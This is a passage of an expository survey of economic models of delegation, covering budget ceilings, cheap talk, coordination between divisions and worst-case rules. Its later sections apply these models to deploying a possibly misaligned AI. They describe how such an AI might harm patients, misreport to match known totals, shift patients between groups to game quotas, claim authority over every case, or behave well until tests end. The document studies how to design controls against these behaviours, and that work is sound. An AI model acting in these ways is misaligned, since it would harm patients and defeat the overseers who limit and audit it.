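If the board in the last section's example supervises two managers with a congruence of 0.8 instead of one, and its cost depends on its total effort, its chance of being informed about each falls from 0.265 to 0.107. Each manager's effort rises from 0.588 to 0.714, and the board's payoff per manager, before salaries, rises from 0.541 to 0.594.

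The direct effect of hiring another manager is the profit they bring in, minus their salary and the cost of the attention they need. The indirect effect is that the board looks less closely at all the other managers, who therefore work harder. If there is a best number of managers, a small change from it makes no difference to the board's payoff, so the two effects must add up to zero. The indirect effect is positive, so the direct effect must be negative. Taken alone, the last manager costs more than they bring in. Aghion and Tirole call this overload, and conclude that a well-designed organisation is always overloaded.

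The board would rather do without the last manager and spend the spare time playing golf. But its managers wouldn't believe that it would keep playing when it could gain by checking their work. They are more likely to believe that it won't check if it has too much to do.

A board that takes on more managers than it can closely supervise gives up some control, because it approves more projects without knowing whether they are the best ones. It also pays for a manager who brings in less than they cost. The method fails if the board watches a few managers closely and ignores the rest, because the managers it watches lose initiative. It can also stop working if the firm grows slowly, because the board learns to supervise its managers more easily. Aghion and Tirole note that fast growth prevents this but increases overload.

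### Having too little time to check

Urgency can make the promise believable in a similar way. Suppose a manager proposes a product that would earn 0.8 a month on average, while the board's favourite would earn 1. Each month of checking loses 0.8 but gives the board roughly a 20% chance of identifying its favourite and earning 0.2 more in every remaining month. Ignoring interest, that chance is worth 0.04 for each month of the product's life, so checking pays only if the product will sell for more than about 20 months. Otherwise the board should approve the proposal at once.

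At a congruence of 0.4, checking is worthwhile for any product that will last more than about three and a half months. As deadlines shorten, a trusted manager therefore gains real authority before a distrusted one does. The board gives up the better products it would have found with more time, and a manager who knows that short deadlines bring authority may try to create urgency.

### Sharing the gains

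Performance pay gives the principal less reason to interfere, because part of any extra profit goes to the agent. Suppose the board in the example pays the manager a tenth of the profit whenever the board's favourite project goes ahead, and the manager values this money on the same scale as the private benefit. The manager's effort rises from 0.588 to 0.690, and the board's chance of being informed falls from 0.265 to 0.202. But the board's payoff falls slightly, from 0.541 to 0.537, because it also pays the bonus on projects it would have found without the manager's help. Aghion and Tirole find that a bonus can be worthwhile, but not if congruence is low and the bonus is too small to change which project the manager recommends.

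They also suggest that large American companies such as DuPont and General Motors shifted real authority to division managers when they reorganised into separate profit centres. The reorganisation made it easier to see how each division had performed, and so to reward its manager.

Splitting the profit among several owners can have the same effect. Each owner does all the work of their own checking but receives only part of the benefit, so each hopes another will do it. With two equal owners in the example, the chance that at least one of them is informed falls to 0.207, and the manager's effort rises to 0.634. The owners' combined payoff rises to 0.585, almost as much as from delegating, and nearly all of that gain comes from their spending less effort on checking. The result can reverse if each owner can learn a little with almost no effort but can't learn more however hard they try. Extra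 owners then mean more checking and less initiative from the manager.

The effect of having principals who want different things, such as two ministries that oversee one agency, is harder to predict. If each has a veto, the agent's proposals may fail more often, and each principal has more reason to investigate because it can't rely on the other's advice. If they decide together, the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

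### A reputation for restraint

A superior who deals with many subordinates can become known for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who overrules projects that would lose money but lets profitable ones go ahead, even when the superior knows of a better one. Whenever that happens, the superior gives up the difference in profit.

An exception for important matters also makes the promise easier to keep, because it removes the largest temptations. If the board in the earlier illustration may overrule whenever it would gain more than 0.3, it only has to resist gains of 0.3 or less. The discount factor it needs falls from 0.956 to about 0.87, assuming the exception leaves the value of delegation at 0.046. But subordinates must be able to tell which matters are important. Oticon's employees saw the committee's decisions to stop projects as arbitrary, even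 though the committee thought it had good reasons.

### Letting the agent act first

Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, an arrangement between full delegation and prior approval. The agent can act without permission, and the principal can reverse the decision later at a cost.

Suppose the right project is worth 1 to a company in most cases and 5 in a few, while the wrong one is worth nothing. Reversing a project once it has started costs 3. If the board discovers that the manager has chosen the wrong project, it will let the choice stand when only 1 is at stake and reverse it when 5 is at stake. An informed board would correct both mistakes under prior approval and could correct neither under full delegation. The manager's initiative also falls between its levels under those two arrangements, because the manager is safe from being overruled in most cases but not all.

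This arrangement relies less on the board's patience. In the earlier illustration, a cost of 0.5 for each reversal would halve the gain from overruling, and the discount factor needed would fall from 0.956 to 0.916. With a cost of 1 or more, the board would never be tempted. However, the board has to live with small mistakes and pay to correct large ones, and if the cost is too high, the large mistakes will stand too.

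Impeachment gives a legislature this kind of power over a president, and takeovers give it to investors over a company's managers. In a takeover, the cost of using the power may be a payment to the departing managers or a premium to the shareholders who sell, so it need not be wasted. A principal who wants the agent to believe a promise not to overrule could therefore agree in advance to compensate the agent for any reversal.

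### Signs that the agent does not believe the promise

An agent who expects the principal to overrule good work may stop proposing things. This is hard to recognise at first, because an honest manager with an effort of 0.588 finds nothing about 41% of the time. A fall in proposals soon after the principal has overruled someone is stronger evidence, especially if other subordinates who saw it happen also start proposing less.

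An agent that doubts the promise may propose only what it expects the principal to approve, so a lack of overrulings does not prove that the agent trusts the promise. The principal can check whether proposals have become more like its own past choices, and can ask which ideas the agent dropped. At Oticon, project groups lobbied the committee and sometimes withheld knowledge from one another, although Foss attributes this largely to competition for staff and approval.

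An agent can also delay a proposal until the principal has no time to check it. Aghion and Tirole note that an agent whose project suits both sides has no reason to wait, since delay only postpones the benefit. A late proposal may therefore be one the principal would reject, and should be checked more closely than an early one. A principal who doesn't have time for that could announce beforehand that late proposals will wait for the next meeting. This threat has the same weakness as a promise not to overrule, because the principal will be tempted to make an exception for a project that looks profitable.

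## Dividing authority among several agents

So far we have assumed that one agent knows everything the principal needs. Often several people each know part of the situation, and their decisions have to fit together. For example, a car maker's northern and southern divisions each know their own buyers, but the company saves money if both build similar cars.

Alfred Chandler thought that when two divisions need to coordinate, someone at the centre must decide for both. He wrote that a large firm without a managerial hierarchy was little more than a "federation of autonomous offices". Alfred Sloan, the long-time head of General Motors, instead left authority with the division managers and set up committees where they could exchange information. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, work out when each view is right.

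### Two divisions that need to match

In their model, each division loses the square of the gap between its decision and the one that best suits its local conditions, plus k times the square of the gap between the two divisions' decisions. A higher k makes it more important for the decisions to match. Each manager knows only their own division's conditions. They give their own division's profit a weight of λ (lambda) and the other's a weight of 1 − λ, so λ is 1/2 for a manager who cares about both equally and 1 for one who cares only about their own.

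The managers communicate through cheap talk whether the company centralises or decentralises. If it centralises, both managers report to a head office that cares equally about both divisions but knows only what they tell it. If it decentralises, the managers report to each other and then decide at the same time.

Suppose northern buyers want a car 10 cm longer than the standard model, k is 1, and the northern manager cares only about the north and expects southern buyers to want the standard length. If head office knew this, it would make the northern car 6 cm longer and the southern one 4 cm longer. The northern manager would prefer 10 cm for both, and would do best if head office believed that northern buyers wanted 15 cm. A southern manager who cared only about the south would respond even less to the truth, so the northern manager would want the southern manager to believe that northern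 buyers wanted 30 cm. The table shows how these figures change with k.

| k | What the north wants head office to believe | What the north wants the south to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9 cm | 120 cm |
| 1 | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| 10 | 19.1 cm | 21 cm |

When matching the two cars hardly matters, head office gives each division roughly what its buyers want, so managers have little reason to exaggerate. As matching becomes more important, head office moves both cars towards a compromise, which gives each manager a reason to exaggerate to pull it their own way. When managers report to each other instead, they have less reason to exaggerate as matching becomes more important, because a southern manager who would otherwise barely react to news from the north is already keen to follow it.

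The listeners know about these incentives, so the managers can credibly report only ranges, as with a single adviser. If b is the proportion by which a manager would like to exaggerate, a share b/(3 + 4b) of the listener's uncertainty remains after the report. As k rises from 0.1 to 10 in this example, that share rises from 3% to 14% for head office and falls from 23% to 15% for the other division. Head office always learns more from a manager's report than the other division does, but each division manager knows their own conditions exactly.

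### How much the managers must care about each other

Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralising is better, however much coordination matters, when λ, the weight a manager puts on their own division's profit, is above 1/2 and below 17/28 (about 0.61). At 17/28, a manager values 1 million of profit in the other division as much as about 650,000 in their own.

The next table applies their formulas to managers just inside the limit and to completely selfish ones. It gives the extra loss compared with a fully informed head office, with the total variance of local conditions set to 1.

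| k | λ = 0.6, centralised | λ = 0.6, decentralised | λ = 1, centralised | λ = 1, decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.084 |

Selfish managers should decide for themselves only when k is below about 0.19. With λ at 0.6, decentralising is better at every k, but at a k of 10 it reduces the extra loss by only about 0.3%, because both arrangements lead to nearly the same compromise when matching is all that matters. The result refutes the claim that coordination always requires a central decision-maker, but it is a weak reason to dismantle a head office that works, since the gain can be this small and decentralising to selfish managers by mistake can do much more harm.

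The result also depends on the divisions being alike and deciding at the same time. If one division decides first, it can choose what suits it and leave the other to adjust. Centralising is then better for any λ above 1/2 once coordination matters enough. The same is true if one division is larger or depends more on matching. Even then, for a given k, decentralising is better if the managers' bias towards their own divisions is small enough, provided the divisions don't differ too much in size.

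A company can reduce λ through pay and promotion, though rewarding managers for their own division's profit also gives them a reason to work hard. Before 1918, General Motors gave each division manager a share of that division's profits, whatever the whole company earned. It later introduced a bonus based on both division and company profits, which Sloan thought mattered almost as much as the committees. BP's exploration division had a similar problem in the early 1990s after it created almost 50 semi-independent units. It set up groups where unit heads could share information, and began to promote people partly for helping other units. These cases fit the model, but they are only two companies, and both changed communication and incentives together.

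Larger studies find that firms centralise more when coordination matters. *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms* (McElheran, 2014) finds this for purchases of information technology, and finds that most firms centralise purchases for some sites and delegate them for others. *Coordination and Organization Design* (Dessein, Lo and Minami, 2022) studied managers at a large retailer. Managers were delegated more authority when local conditions were more volatile, provided their departments had little need to coordinate. Where the need to coordinate was great, delegation was roughly 10% lower under high uncertainty about demand than under low uncertainty, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. This is compatible with the model, in which volatility multiplies the losses from both arrangements by the same factor and so increases the extra loss from choosing the wrong one.

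Laboratory results are less favourable to decentralising. In the experiment reported in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Management*, two divisions had to settle on a product. Groups did better with a central manager, although theory predicted the opposite. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, found that people communicated almost as well as they could have but used the information badly.

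### Giving up one decision to get better advice on another

Sometimes one agent knows the facts behind two linked decisions. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, finds that the principal can then "trade control for information" by handing over one decision to get better advice on the other. This works only if the decisions are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile.

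Suppose head office has to set the production capacity, y₁, and the advertising, y₂, for a new product, and only the division head knows the demand, θ. The company's profit is K − (y₁ − θ)² − (y₂ − θ)² + 2g·y₁y₂, where K is a constant. The last term measures how the decisions interact, and g is positive when they are complements. The division head acts as if demand were (1 + a)θ. In this example, a is 0.3 and g is 0.5.

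If demand is 10, head office would like capacity and advertising both to be 20, while the division head would like both to be 26. If head office makes both decisions, the division head wants it to believe that demand is 13. If the division head sets advertising instead, head office expects more advertising and so builds more capacity, 22 instead of 20 when it believes demand is 10. To get a capacity of 26, the division head now needs head office to believe that demand is only 11.8. With less reason to exaggerate, the division head can tell head office more about demand, and the share of head office's uncertainty that remains falls from 29% to 20%.

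Substitutes have the opposite effect. Suppose the two decisions are how many sales staff to hire and how many outside dealers to sign up, and g is −0.3. If the division head does the hiring, head office expects the division head to hire too many staff and signs up fewer dealers to compensate. The division head, who wants more dealers, then exaggerates more. The remaining uncertainty rises from 29% to 40%.

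The table gives head office's losses compared with full information, with the variance of demand set to 1:

| | Keep both | Hand over one | Hand over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (g = 0.5) | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.44 |
| Substitutes (g = −0.3) | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Even with complements, the trade is worthwhile only for a moderate conflict of interest. When g is 0.5, head office should hand over one decision if the division head wants between 20% and about 34% more than demand justifies. It should hand over both if the excess is smaller and keep both if it is larger. Alonso also finds that the trade is never worthwhile with an agent who wants too little rather than too much, because that agent's advice is worse to begin with.

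Better information is the only benefit of sharing control in this model, which assumes that the agent is equally biased about both decisions. If the agent is much more biased about one of them, the principal has a simpler reason to keep that one.

Delegating one decision can also lead other people to report more honestly. *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher, 2022) models a multinational that designs two products, where the same facts matter for both. If some local managers disagree with headquarters about only the first product, they have a reason to distort those facts. Headquarters can remove that reason by delegating the decision about the first product. But if a manager disagrees with headquarters about both products, and a lie that helped the manager on one would hurt them on the other, the manager will report honestly and headquarters should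 keep both decisions.

### Choosing among several informed agents

A single decision can also depend on facts known to different people. In *Delegation in Teams* (Arve and Honryo, 2025), the right decision is the sum of several numbers, each known to a different agent. The principal can collect reports from all the agents and decide, or choose one agent to collect the others' reports and decide.

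If two agents know equally much, the principal should choose the less biased one. With three or more, a more biased agent may be the better choice because the others will tell that agent more. Suppose three department heads each know one part of a project's cost, and each part can vary over a range of 10 million. They want to spend 0.2, 0.4 and 2 million too much. With the range scaled to 1, the principal's expected losses are:

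| Who decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Principal | 0.081 |
| Head who wants 0.2 million extra | 0.060 |
| Head who wants 0.4 million extra | 0.055 |
| Head who wants 2 million extra | 0.140 |

The second head overspends slightly more than the first, but their bias is closer to the third head's, so the third gives them a more precise report. Arve and Honryo prove that when all the agents are biased in the same direction, the most biased is never the best choice to make the decision. If all the agents are very biased, the loss of control matters more than the information, so the least biased should decide.

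When agents have opposite biases, it can be better for the principal to decide. Suppose one agent wants a decision an eighth of the range above the principal's ideal, and another wants one an eighth below. Each agent can credibly tell the principal something, but they can't credibly tell each other anything because their own ideals are a quarter of the range apart.

If the biases are so large that even the principal learns nothing, grouping like-minded agents under leaders who report for them may help. When two of four agents want a quarter of the range too much and the other two want a quarter too little, grouping reduces the loss from 0.333 to 0.292. Each leader knows more than any one member, so the bias is smaller relative to the leader's information. If the biases are a sixth of the range, though, separate reports work better.

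### Sorting a bundle of decisions

1. Separate out the decisions that don't affect each other and don't depend on the same facts. The principal can judge each of these alone, by comparing the agent's bias with their own typical error.

2. If linked decisions depend on facts known to different people, hand each decision to the person who knows its facts if they care enough about each other's results, with 65% as a rough guide. Do the same if the link is weak. Otherwise keep the decisions and ask for reports.

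3. If one person knows the facts behind several linked decisions, hand over all of them when the bias is small and keep all of them when it is large. In between, consider handing over one of a pair of complements, but don't split substitutes to get better advice.

4. If one decision needs facts from several people who lean the same way, place it with a lead agent whose views are close to the principal's and not too far from the others'. Keep it if they pull in opposite directions.

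A lead agent may also work well for linked decisions when one division knows much more than the other. Alonso and colleagues find that letting one division decide first and the other follow works better than giving the first division both decisions.

Once the facts are known, the principal can check whether it divided authority well. If two divisions would repeatedly have earned more joint profit had their decisions been closer together, their managers probably care too little about each other's divisions, and the principal should change their incentives or centralise. If the principal makes the decisions and the managers regularly report conditions more extreme than those they turn out to have faced, centralising may be depriving it of too much information.

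After delegating one of two decisions, the principal should check whether the agent's advice on the other has become more accurate. If it has become less accurate, the decisions may be substitutes, and the same person should probably make both. If colleagues tell the principal facts they withheld from a lead agent, the lead's preferences may be too far from theirs, even if they are close to the principal's.

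## Setting limits when the agent's aims are unknown

All the rules so far require an estimate of the agent's bias, but it does not have to be exact. The finance director's ceiling of 18 million is best for a department head who always wants 2 million too much. If the department head actually wants 3 million too much, the best ceiling is 17 million, but keeping it at 18 million raises the director's loss by only about 2%.

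The director faces a much larger problem if the department head might be trying to make the budget as wrong as possible. A hostile department head would choose whichever end of the permitted range, zero or 18 million, was further from the right amount. The director's expected loss would then be 0.516, about six times the 0.083 from deciding alone. A ceiling based on an average bias can't solve this problem, because a hostile agent has no fixed bias.

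If the director knew how likely hostility was, they could still compare the options by expected loss. With a ceiling of 18 million, delegating beats deciding alone if the chance of hostility is below about 15%. But a principal may have no basis for estimating this probability, particularly if a hostile agent would hide its aims.

### Judging a rule by its best and worst results

Worst-case evaluation doesn't require probabilities. For each possible rule, the principal works out the worst result consistent with what they know, then picks the rule whose worst result is least bad. Economists call this the max-min criterion. If the agent may be hostile, using this criterion usually means giving the agent no discretion, because a hostile agent can misuse any freedom it has.

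A less cautious method, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, also counts the best result. The principal chooses a weight η (eta) between 0 and 1 and scores each rule as

η × worst result + (1 − η) × best result

The principal assumes the worst case when η = 1 and the best case when η = 0. The weight η measures caution and is not exactly a probability, since most agents are neither perfectly loyal nor perfectly hostile.

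### Letting an AI choose which patients to treat

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) applies this weighted score to an AI system that decides which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The principal, called the designer, knows what share of each patient group the treatment would help, but not which patients. The AI can identify those patients from extra data, such as medical images or clinical notes. It is either aligned and seeks the best result for the designer, or misaligned and seeks the worst.

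The designer can set two limits. One is a treatment rate, which fixes the share of each group that the AI must treat but lets it choose the patients, much as Frankel's rule did for hiring managers. The other is a pair of bounds on how much the AI's data can reveal about a patient's chance of benefiting. With bounds of 1/3 and 1, for example, the AI cannot use the data to identify patients whose chance is below one in three. The designer might try to enforce such bounds by withholding some data or merging detailed categories into broad ones.

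Suppose a treatment would help 400 of a group's 900 patients, a success rate of 4/9, and harm the other 500. The designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If the designer gives the AI unrestricted data and has it treat 400 patients, an aligned AI treats the 400 who benefit and scores +400, while a misaligned AI treats 400 who are harmed and scores −400. The weighted score is 5/8 × (−400) + 3/8 × 400 = −100, or −1/9 per patient, which is worse than the score of 0 from treating nobody.

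Lowering the treatment rate does not solve this. If the AI treats 200 patients, the best and worst results are +200 and −200, and the weighted score is still negative. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the data are unrestricted, every unit of improvement in the best case makes the worst case one unit worse. A rate limit therefore reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount.

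Now suppose the designer restricts the data so that the bounds are 1/3 and 1, and has the AI treat 150 patients. An aligned AI can still score +150. A misaligned AI can't find patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, so at least 50 of the 150 benefit and at most 100 are harmed, which makes its lowest possible score −50. The weighted score is 5/8 × (−50) + 3/8 × 150 = +25, or +1/36 per patient.

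The figure of 150 follows from the bounds. If 150 patients are certain to benefit and the other 750 each have a one-in-three chance, the treatment helps 150 + 250 = 400 people, which matches the known total. If more than 150 were certain to benefit, the average chance for the rest would fall below one in three. In general, for a success rate p, the best share to treat is (p − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound).

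With these limits, an aligned AI helps only 150 patients instead of 400. The limits are still worthwhile because they reduce the worst-case loss by more, from −400 to −50.

When p is below one half, the best lower bound is 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)), or zero if that is negative. For the same 900 patients, this gives:

| Weight on the worst case | Lower bound | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
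|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 400 | +400 | −400 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 300 | +300 | −200 |
| 0.625 | 0.33 | 150 | +150 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 51 | +51 | −9 |
| 0.9 or more | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the bounds are lopsided

The upper bound is 1 in every row of the table. Suppose the designer also removed any data that could show a chance of success above 2/3. Under the formula, the AI would then treat 300 patients. At best it would help 200 and harm 100, and at worst it would help 100 and harm 200. The weighted score would fall from +25 to −25.

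Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody in this group, so an aligned AI is useful only for finding patients who will benefit. Evidence that the treatment would clearly harm someone does little to help with this, but a misaligned AI needs that evidence.

In groups where the treatment usually helps, the bounds reverse. Suppose it would help 700 of 1,000 patients. Without the AI, the designer would treat everyone, for a score of 700 − 300 = 400, so an aligned AI is useful for finding the patients to leave out. With a weight of about 0.55 on the worst case, the designer should set no lower bound, set an upper bound of about 0.8, and have the AI leave out 125 patients. At best, the treatment would have harmed all 125, and the score rises to 525. At worst, it would have helped 100 of them, and the score falls to 325.

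### Which groups to start with

Fudenberg and Liang's example has three age groups. The designer should stop using the AI once the weight on the worst case reaches the value in the last column.

| Age group | Success rate | Without the AI | Stop using the AI at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | Treat nobody | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | Treat everyone | 0.71 |
| 75+ | 1/10 | Treat nobody | 0.56 |

A designer with a weight of 5/8 should therefore use the AI for the two younger groups and treat nobody in the oldest. The cut-off is 1/(1 + 2|p − 1/2|), so it is highest in groups whose success rate p is close to one half, where the designer is least sure whether to treat.

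The reason is that the lower bound can't exceed the group's average. In the oldest group, the lower bound on the chance of success is at most 10%, so each treatment loses at least 0.8 in the worst case (0.1 − 0.9) and gains 1 in the best. In the youngest group, the lower bound can be almost 44%, and each treatment then loses only about 0.11 in the worst case.

Starting the AI on the patients for whom the answer seems obvious, as a cautious hospital might prefer, is a mistake in this model, because those are the groups where a misaligned AI can do the most harm for each unit of possible benefit. Which groups should come first also depends on how bad harm is. If harming a patient were three times as bad as helping one is good, treatment would be worthwhile only above a 75% chance of success, and the designer would measure each group's distance from 75% instead of 50%.

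### Taking advice from an adviser who may be hostile

A principal who keeps the decision can limit how much advice influences their choice. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. The principal has some information of their own and wants the best worst-case result.

The best rule is to set a "trust region", a range of beliefs within which the decision-maker accepts the adviser's report. If a report falls outside the range, the decision-maker acts on the nearest edge instead. For instance, a doctor might accept an AI's estimate of a patient's chance of benefiting from a treatment when it is between 20% and 80%, and act on 80% if the AI reports 99%. The advice is useful only if the adviser is honest often enough, and Dworczak and Smolin derive how often that is.

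### When not knowing justifies more freedom

In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) also use worst-case evaluation, but they find that doubt about the agent's aims can justify giving it more freedom, not less as in the results so far. The doubt they consider is narrower. According to *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), they assume that the principal knows the agent's ideal action in each situation but has limited knowledge of its other preferences. For example, the finance director knows that the department head wants 2 million too much, but not what the department head would choose if that amount were unavailable.

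This makes gaps in the permitted range unattractive. Suppose the director bans budgets between 8 and 12 million, as in an earlier example, and the right amount is 7 million. The department head wants 9 million and must choose 8 or 12. The earlier calculation assumed they would take the nearer figure, but if they hate being short of money, they may take 12 million, which is 5 million too much. In the cases the ban affects, the worst-case average squared miss (in millions) is 17.3, compared with 4 if the director lifts the ban.

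A ceiling doesn't create this doubt. A department head who wants 19 million but can't have more than 18 million will take 18 million, as long as they prefer the larger of any two budgets below 19 million. Alonso and colleagues show that an interval is therefore always best for broad classes of unknown preferences when decisions lie on a line. In slides from 2025, they add that the best interval is the same as in Holmström's model, so the best ceiling is still 18 million.

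They also show that an interval remains best when the principal knows only roughly which decision the agent prefers. If the director knows only that the bias is between 1 and 3 million, the ceiling with the best worst-case result is 17 million, which is also the best ceiling for a known bias of 3 million.

Simple intervals are a good response to doubt about how the agent will react to a limit, but not always to doubt about the facts. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the principal knows the agent's upward bias but not how likely each situation is, and the best rule can forbid choices just above a common default. An agent who would otherwise raise the figure slightly then stays at the default.

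### Limits that push the problem elsewhere

When an agent makes more than one decision, a limit can do harm that the principal didn't foresee. Suppose a department runs two programmes, and its head decides how much to change spending on each from last year's level. The head and the director agree on the mix of changes, but the director wants changes only 60% as large as the head does. The director could limit the overall size of the change.

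If the director knew that the head would respond by scaling everything back and keeping the mix, the best limit would be 43% of the largest change the head could want. (The formula is λ/(2 − λ), where λ is 0.6 here, if all sizes of change are equally likely.) But the head might respond by changing the mix, for instance by spending almost the whole allowance on one programme. With the largest change scaled to 1, the director's losses are:

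| Rule | If the head keeps the mix | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Changes of up to 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.094 |
| Full discretion | 0.053 | 0.053 |

Full discretion has the best worst case because the head then does what they most want, which the director knows. It even permits changes that the director would not choose in any situation. However, if the director wanted changes less than half as large as those the head wants, the best worst-case rule would allow no changes. In this example, doubt about how the head responds to limits leads the director to give either full discretion or none. Alonso and colleagues explain in the August 2025 version of their slides that a limit on distance alone triggers unpredictable changes of direction.

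A similar argument applies to an agent who makes many decisions and disagrees with the principal about only a few. Limiting the disputed decisions might lead the agent to distort the others. Alonso and colleagues find that if the two sides agree on enough decisions, the principal should set no limits, a version of the ally principle. If losses are quadratic and every combination of circumstances is equally likely, more than 12 agreed decisions for each disputed one is enough.

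That conclusion is hard to accept as practical advice because it assumes the principal has no idea how the agent's decisions are connected. A director who caps a department's travel spending can usually be confident that its head won't respond by hiring the wrong engineers, so the cap is safe. The argument is stronger where decisions compete for the same money or staff time, because a limit on one is likely to affect the others.

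The same worst-case reasoning rules out bonuses. If the principal doesn't know how much the agent cares about money, the worst case is an agent who cares only about money and takes whichever decision pays most. Alonso and colleagues find that outcome worse than not delegating.

### Why the two papers give different advice

In both papers, the principal moves towards the arrangement whose result they can predict. The principal in Alonso and colleagues' paper knows what the agent would do without limits, so removing them eliminates the uncertainty. The designer in Fudenberg and Liang's paper doesn't know what the AI would do without limits, but does know the result of treating everyone or nobody.

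Applying Alonso and colleagues' method to an agent that might prefer any decision shows how close it is to Fudenberg and Liang's. In the worst case, such an agent takes the most harmful decision on the list. Adding options can only make that outcome worse, so the best list has a single item, and the director in effect decides alone. Fudenberg and Liang's designer uses the AI only because the weighted score also counts the best case.

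The same distinction explains when quotas work. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) considers a principal who delegates many decisions without knowing the agent's preferences. The rules that do best in the worst case can be rankings, quotas or budgets, and under them every type of agent behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences. Both loan officers in the earlier example behaved this way under a quota because they ranked the loans in the same order as the bank. An officer who wanted to ruin the bank would fill the quota with the worst loans, just as a misaligned AI fills its treatment quota with the wrong patients.

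A principal choosing between the two approaches should therefore ask what the agent would do without limits. If long experience clearly shows that the agent's choices would be tolerable, a simple ceiling or full discretion is probably best. If the agent might do the opposite of what the principal wants, the principal should restrict what the agent knows and how many cases it can affect.

### Trusting an agent with everything or with one task

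Both papers take a particular task as given. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares how much alignment a principal needs before handing over one kind of decision with how much is needed before handing over every decision that might come up.

A principal should delegate every decision only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned with the principal; being better informed isn't enough. It can be proved that, if the range of possible decisions is wide enough, full delegation requires the principal to agree with the agent's preference between any two options, once the principal knows what the agent believes and values. If they would still rank even one pair differently, the principal should keep any decision where those are the only two options.

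For a limited set of decisions, the principal can tolerate more disagreement. In one example, a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it doesn't. The agent puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal thinks the agent is far too timid, and that it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%.

If x is 0.5, the agent takes the bet exactly when it will rain. If x is 0.9, the agent always refuses, although the principal would want to accept after hearing "60%". But the principal would have refused that bet too without the agent's information. Delegating is therefore better for some values of x and never worse, even though the principal and agent disagree about some bets.

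Herrmann and colleagues also consider what they call reach, the decisions an agent is able to take on. Suppose Alice can open any of three boxes that come her way, and averages 0.67 if she opens only those with a non-negative expected value. Bob shares her beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, so he averages 1.9. Alice should let Bob choose even if he keeps a fee of 1 each time. But greater reach can also give an agent access to much worse options. A principal could safely delegate to a completely hostile agent only if the worst thing it could do was better than the principal's own best option.

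The principal can also learn whether to delegate by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results. In simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning method settled on the right choice. They caution that this approach becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Trial and error also assumes that the agent behaves the same way throughout, but a hostile agent might behave well until an important enough decision comes up.

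Fudenberg and Liang mention a possible remedy from a 2024 paper by Eric Chen and colleagues, which is to test an AI many times without telling it which tasks are real. If the AI can't remember earlier tasks, a misaligned one either slips up or behaves well to avoid detection. This fails if the AI can tell tests from real ones.

### What the principal must be able to check

A ceiling works only if the principal sees each decision and can block any that exceed the limit. A department head who can split a purchase in two, or charge it to another budget, can get around a spending ceiling. The principal also needs to know whether the agent is likely to want too much or too little, because a ceiling offers little protection against an agent who may want far too little.

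To check a treatment rate, the designer has to count how many people in each group received treatment. Fudenberg and Liang consider this relatively easy to audit, and note that regulators already use approval rates in lending and selection rates in hiring as signs that a closer review is needed. The group labels and success rates should come from a source the AI can't influence. Otherwise a misaligned AI could move patients between groups to meet each quota.

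The 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang's paper shows what can go wrong if the AI reports who needs treatment and the designer doesn't fix a treatment rate. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and new data separates them perfectly from the other 60%. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate the designer already knows. The designer then treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6 per patient. With a fixed treatment rate of 40%, the worst possible score is −0.4.

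Bounds on the AI's data are the hardest limit to enforce. The designer has to know how much the data could reveal to a system that may find patterns the designer can't, and prevent the AI from getting other data. Removing a test result achieves little if the AI can infer it from the clinical notes. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose the bounds directly and leave open how to derive them from real data. This is the main obstacle to using their result, because the improvement over a plain rate limit comes entirely from the bounds.

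If the bounds fail in the example with 900 patients, a misaligned AI could harm all 150 people it treats. The weighted score would then be −37.5 instead of +25, and the designer would have been better off not using the AI. The treatment rate would still limit the harm to 150 patients, so a designer who doubts the bounds should set a lower rate than the formula gives.

Delegating one kind of decision requires someone to notice when a case falls outside it. A hospital that trusts an AI to choose which patients get one treatment has no reason to trust it with a new treatment, or with patients unlike those it has seen. If the AI decides which cases fall within its authority, a misaligned AI can include all of them, and the hospital has in effect delegated every decision.

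## Checking the predictions against how people behave

The models assume that a principal cares about the payoff from a decision but not about who makes it. Experiments suggest that many people care about both. In the main laboratory test of Aghion and Tirole's model, principals delegated in only about 40% of the cases where delegating would have earned them more money.

### Aghion and Tirole's model as a card game

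In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) gave pairs of participants, each made up of a principal and an agent, 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. The other 35 lay face down. One of these was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's favourite and the rest paid nothing. Players earned 40 points from their own favourite and either 35 or 20 from the other player's, depending on the version of the game.

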